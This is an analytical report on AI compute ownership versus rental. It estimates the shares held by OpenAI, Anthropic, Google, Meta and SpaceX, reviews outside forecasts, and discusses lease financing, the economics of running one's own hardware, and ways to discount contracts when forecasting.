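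SpaceX kept adding chips at Colossus 2, which had reached about 1.5 million H100e by the autumn. It also agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e to Google from October. The Google deal is hard to classify because it depends on who uses the chips. If Google passes them to DeepMind, they count as contracted because an outside company owns them, even though DeepMind still gets its compute from its parent. If Google rents them to cloud customers, they don't count toward DeepMind's total.

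### The five developers' share of the world

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent, including 10 to 15 per cent for OpenAI, and that the labs at Google and Meta had roughly another 15 per cent.

The medians it published in September support this. They add up to 6.15 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Assuming a two-quarter lag reduces the number in operation to 12 million, but it also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running and that OpenAI had fewer of the new Blackwells. With those three estimates lowered to match, the total is about 5.4 million, or 45 per cent, which is still below half, though not by a wide margin. Without that adjustment, the share would be slightly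 more than half.

Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest, but suggests it is used by smaller language model developers and companies that run freely downloadable models, and for recommender systems and AI for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic could expand into this compute. Long contracts tie up much of it, although Colossus 1 shows that a developer can take over compute somebody else is already using.

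Their share of the total changes at a rate that depends only on the ratio between their growth and the world's:

share after t years = share now × (developers' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ᵗ

Epoch AI's illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at 20 per cent. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so they grow a third faster:

time to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 years

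Epoch AI rounds this to two and a half years and projects that the two companies will use about 80 per cent of the world's compute within five years. The same growth would take their share past 100 per cent after 5.6 years, so that growth has to end before then.

The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists newer rates from November 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, while the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

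| Developers' growth per year | World's growth per year | Time for their share to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years |
| 3.5× | 2.6× | 2.3 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never |

For the two companies together, 3.5-fold growth is a reasonable middle value, and it gives nearly the same answer as the original illustration. But it is based on spending, so it probably overstates growth in compute. GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May, so each dollar bought less compute than the year before.

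Epoch AI calculates that once the room runs out, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a simple estimate is that spending would have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or roughly threefold, each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

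### What other forecasts imply

Most published forecasts cover how much compute a developer will have but not who will own it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold annually, a little slower than its threefold growth in 2024 and 2025. Its compute would grow faster than its power capacity because of newer chips.

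Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and describes this as growth of 2.5 to 3 times. That fits OpenAI, which started from 1.9 gigawatts, but Anthropic started from about 1.4 and would have to grow roughly fourfold. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that it expected Anthropic to reach only 3 to 4 gigawatts. Anthropic's later spending makes the higher forecast more plausible but can't confirm it, because expensive short-term compute inflated the bill.

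Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, made the boldest forecast, arguing in August that OpenAI and Anthropic are on a path to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to The Signal (2026). They had about 18 per cent at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, and they pass 50 per cent in the middle of 2029. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead, they would pass 50 per cent in the spring of 2028. Patel's date therefore requires both companies to keep spending at Anthropic's pace, without price increases absorbing any of the money.

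The oldest of these forecasts, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* from April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. That rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates vendors had sold. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 135 million by the end of 2027, so the forecast now looks somewhat low. The paper also projected that the leading developer would hold 15 to 20 per cent of the total by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025.

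### Projecting the split

The contracted share can rise even if no developer changes how it gets its compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of theirs, are growing fastest. The scenarios below start from the 49 per cent. Their growth rates are assumptions based on Epoch AI's expectation of about fourfold growth for those two and threefold growth for the industry. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their labs' compute is growing.

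| Scenario | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All five grow at the same rate | 49% | 49% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic grow 4× a year and the others 3×, with no change in how they get compute | 56% | 63% |
| The same growth, but OpenAI and Anthropic own a fifth of what they add | 48% | 51% |

If OpenAI and Anthropic had owned about a sixth of the compute they added in 2026, the contracted share would have stayed at 49 per cent. They would have had to buy about 1.5 million H100e, at a cost of about $32 billion if the chips were Blackwells and Epoch AI's round figure for servers and networks is right. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year was $482 million, so OpenAI, whose capital spending isn't public, would have had to spend nearly all of the $32 billion.

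Other developments in 2026 point to a higher share. SpaceX had at most about 1.2 million H100e left for its own lab in the autumn, excluding Colossus 1 and the chips it promised Google. This was less than threefold growth from 0.64 million. Using 1.2 million in the second scenario raises the 2026 result from 56 to 58 per cent. Meta's reported cloud deals, worth $7 to 8 billion a year at full rate, would give it about 640,000 H100e at 2025 prices, seven times what it was probably renting at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that Meta may also start selling some of its own capacity. That would leave fewer chips for Meta's lab and might add to the amount a competitor rents.

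A reasonable central guess is that 55 to 60 per cent of AI compute will be contracted out at the end of 2026. The 2025 figure behind this guess is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, and growth adds further uncertainty.

### Why developers kept renting

Renting is a fast way for AI developers to get compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises research which found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer facing that shortage will rent chips wherever they are already running. Developers pay for this with rising revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

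Renting also lets a developer use other companies' credit. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American compute, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, and Anthropic borrowed none of it.

About $34.5 billion of this is the Broadcom-backed debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs that a special purpose vehicle leases to Anthropic. The lenders fall into three groups.

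| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Epoch AI points out that Broadcom's support explains at most the 2.75-point gap between the A2 and B rates, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. On $24 billion, that gap is worth $660 million a year. Anthropic might pay closer to the B rate if it borrowed to buy the chips itself, so leasing from a company with a strong backer can be cheaper than buying on credit.

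The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They lease it to the data-centre operator Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a summary of a Fortune report, lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, in addition to Broadcom's $42 billion. Such financing from suppliers makes renting more attractive.

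The TPU deal may be the first of many. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Twenty gigawatts of TPUv7 chips would provide about 27 million H100e, more than vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If special purpose vehicles own those chips, as in the first deal, all of that compute will be contracted out. So far, the partners have financed only about a twentieth of the planned capacity.

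Lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation for contracting out compute. thezvi notes from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing. At Epoch AI's round figure for the cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 5 gigawatts of servers and networks. But Anthropic signed many of its contracts when it had far less, and it has good reason to keep the cash. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its payments to cloud companies are fixed.

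### What favours self-operation

The clearest argument for running one's own machines is cost. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that Anthropic's recent contracts with Nscale and Lambda for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems cost about $16 million per megawatt a year. A building with power but no chips rents for about $2 million per megawatt.

The difference of $14 million isn't all savings, since the developer still has to pay for chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networks, repaid over five years at 8.5 per cent interest, they cost $6.6 million a year. Electricity adds about $0.7 million at $80 per megawatt-hour:

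$2.0 million + $6.6 million + $0.7 million = $9.3 million per megawatt a year

Self-operation would then be about 40 per cent cheaper, before counting staff and repairs. Vera Rubin systems probably cost more than the round figure, which would shrink the saving, but they would have to cost about $52 million per megawatt to eliminate it. The developer would also bear the risk of idle or outdated chips, though a long rental contract already puts most of that risk on it.

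Most of this saving comes from bypassing the cloud company, which a developer can do without owning chips. Anthropic Direct, with its leased TPUs, is an example. 22V Research calls this strategy vertical integration, which is accurate in the sense of operational control, but the capacity is still contracted. The contracted share, measured by ownership, may keep rising even while AI developers are reported to be building their own data centres, and a forecaster could mistake those reports for a sign that it will fall.

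OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom in about nine months. The Signal reports that it does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell, according to OpenAI's measurements and tests by SemiAnalysis, and CRN reports that Broadcom has begun shipping it. The chips will be self-operated only if OpenAI also buys and runs them, and the financing platform that Broadcom is setting up gives OpenAI an alternative to buying them.

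Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes both companies as reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, but Anthropic's filing still points to leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly 700 times its capital spending for the half-year.

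Anthropic could still come to own the chips at its leased sites. The chip leases run for five years, but the building lease at Lake Mariner, one of the Fluidstack sites, runs for ten, with options for another ten. Some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20. When the first chip leases end, around 2031, Anthropic will still have the building and the power. It could then buy the replacement chips, which would change the site from contracted to self-operated without new construction.

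### Putting contract terms into a forecast

Developers have to order compute well before they use it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Contracts signed in the second half of 2026 therefore cover most of the capacity due to run at the end of 2027, and contracts signed in 2027 will mainly affect 2028. The exception is compute that already exists, such as Colossus 1, which Anthropic was probably using within weeks of signing.

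A forecast can start from the signed contracts and discount each one:

expected compute = contracted capacity × chance of delivery by the date × chance that the contract is still in force

In this invented example, a developer has four contracts, each for a million H100e at the end of 2027.

| Contract | Chance of delivery | Chance still in force | Expected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay cloud contract, data centre under construction | 90% | 100% | 900,000 |
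| Chips already running, 90-day exit for either side | 100% | 70% | 700,000 |
| Long contract, supplier has not yet secured a building | 50% | 100% | 500,000 |
| Capacity that depends on the developer's revenue | 90% | 80% | 720,000 |
| **Total** | | | **2,820,000** |

Adding up the announcements would give 4 million, about 40 per cent too much.

The 90-day exit matters to Anthropic because, at full capacity, the SpaceX contracts will cost nearly as much per quarter as its whole compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's May prospectus in which this exit had no minimum period. The later contracts include initial periods, which make the arrangement slightly firmer.

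The contracted share also depends on where the chips go when a contract fails. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back for its own lab, the chips would leave the contracted total but stay in the five developers' total. On end-of-2025 figures, the contracted share would fall from 54 to 49 per cent. If the same amount of rented compute were never built, both totals would be smaller, and the share would fall only to 51 or 52 per cent.

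The probabilities in such a forecast aren't independent. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. With TPUv7 chips, that is about 4.7 million H100e, four times Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. But Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports that, according to Broadcom's filing, the capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. A fall in demand for Claude would therefore reduce this capacity and, at the same time, give Anthropic a reason to leave the SpaceX contracts.

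Take-or-pay contracts would have the opposite effect. In a slump, Anthropic would owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments even if it didn't need the chips, so it would probably first cancel flexible rentals and delay buying its own chips. Because Epoch AI counts idle compute as used, the contracted share could then stay large for years after the workloads that justified it ended.
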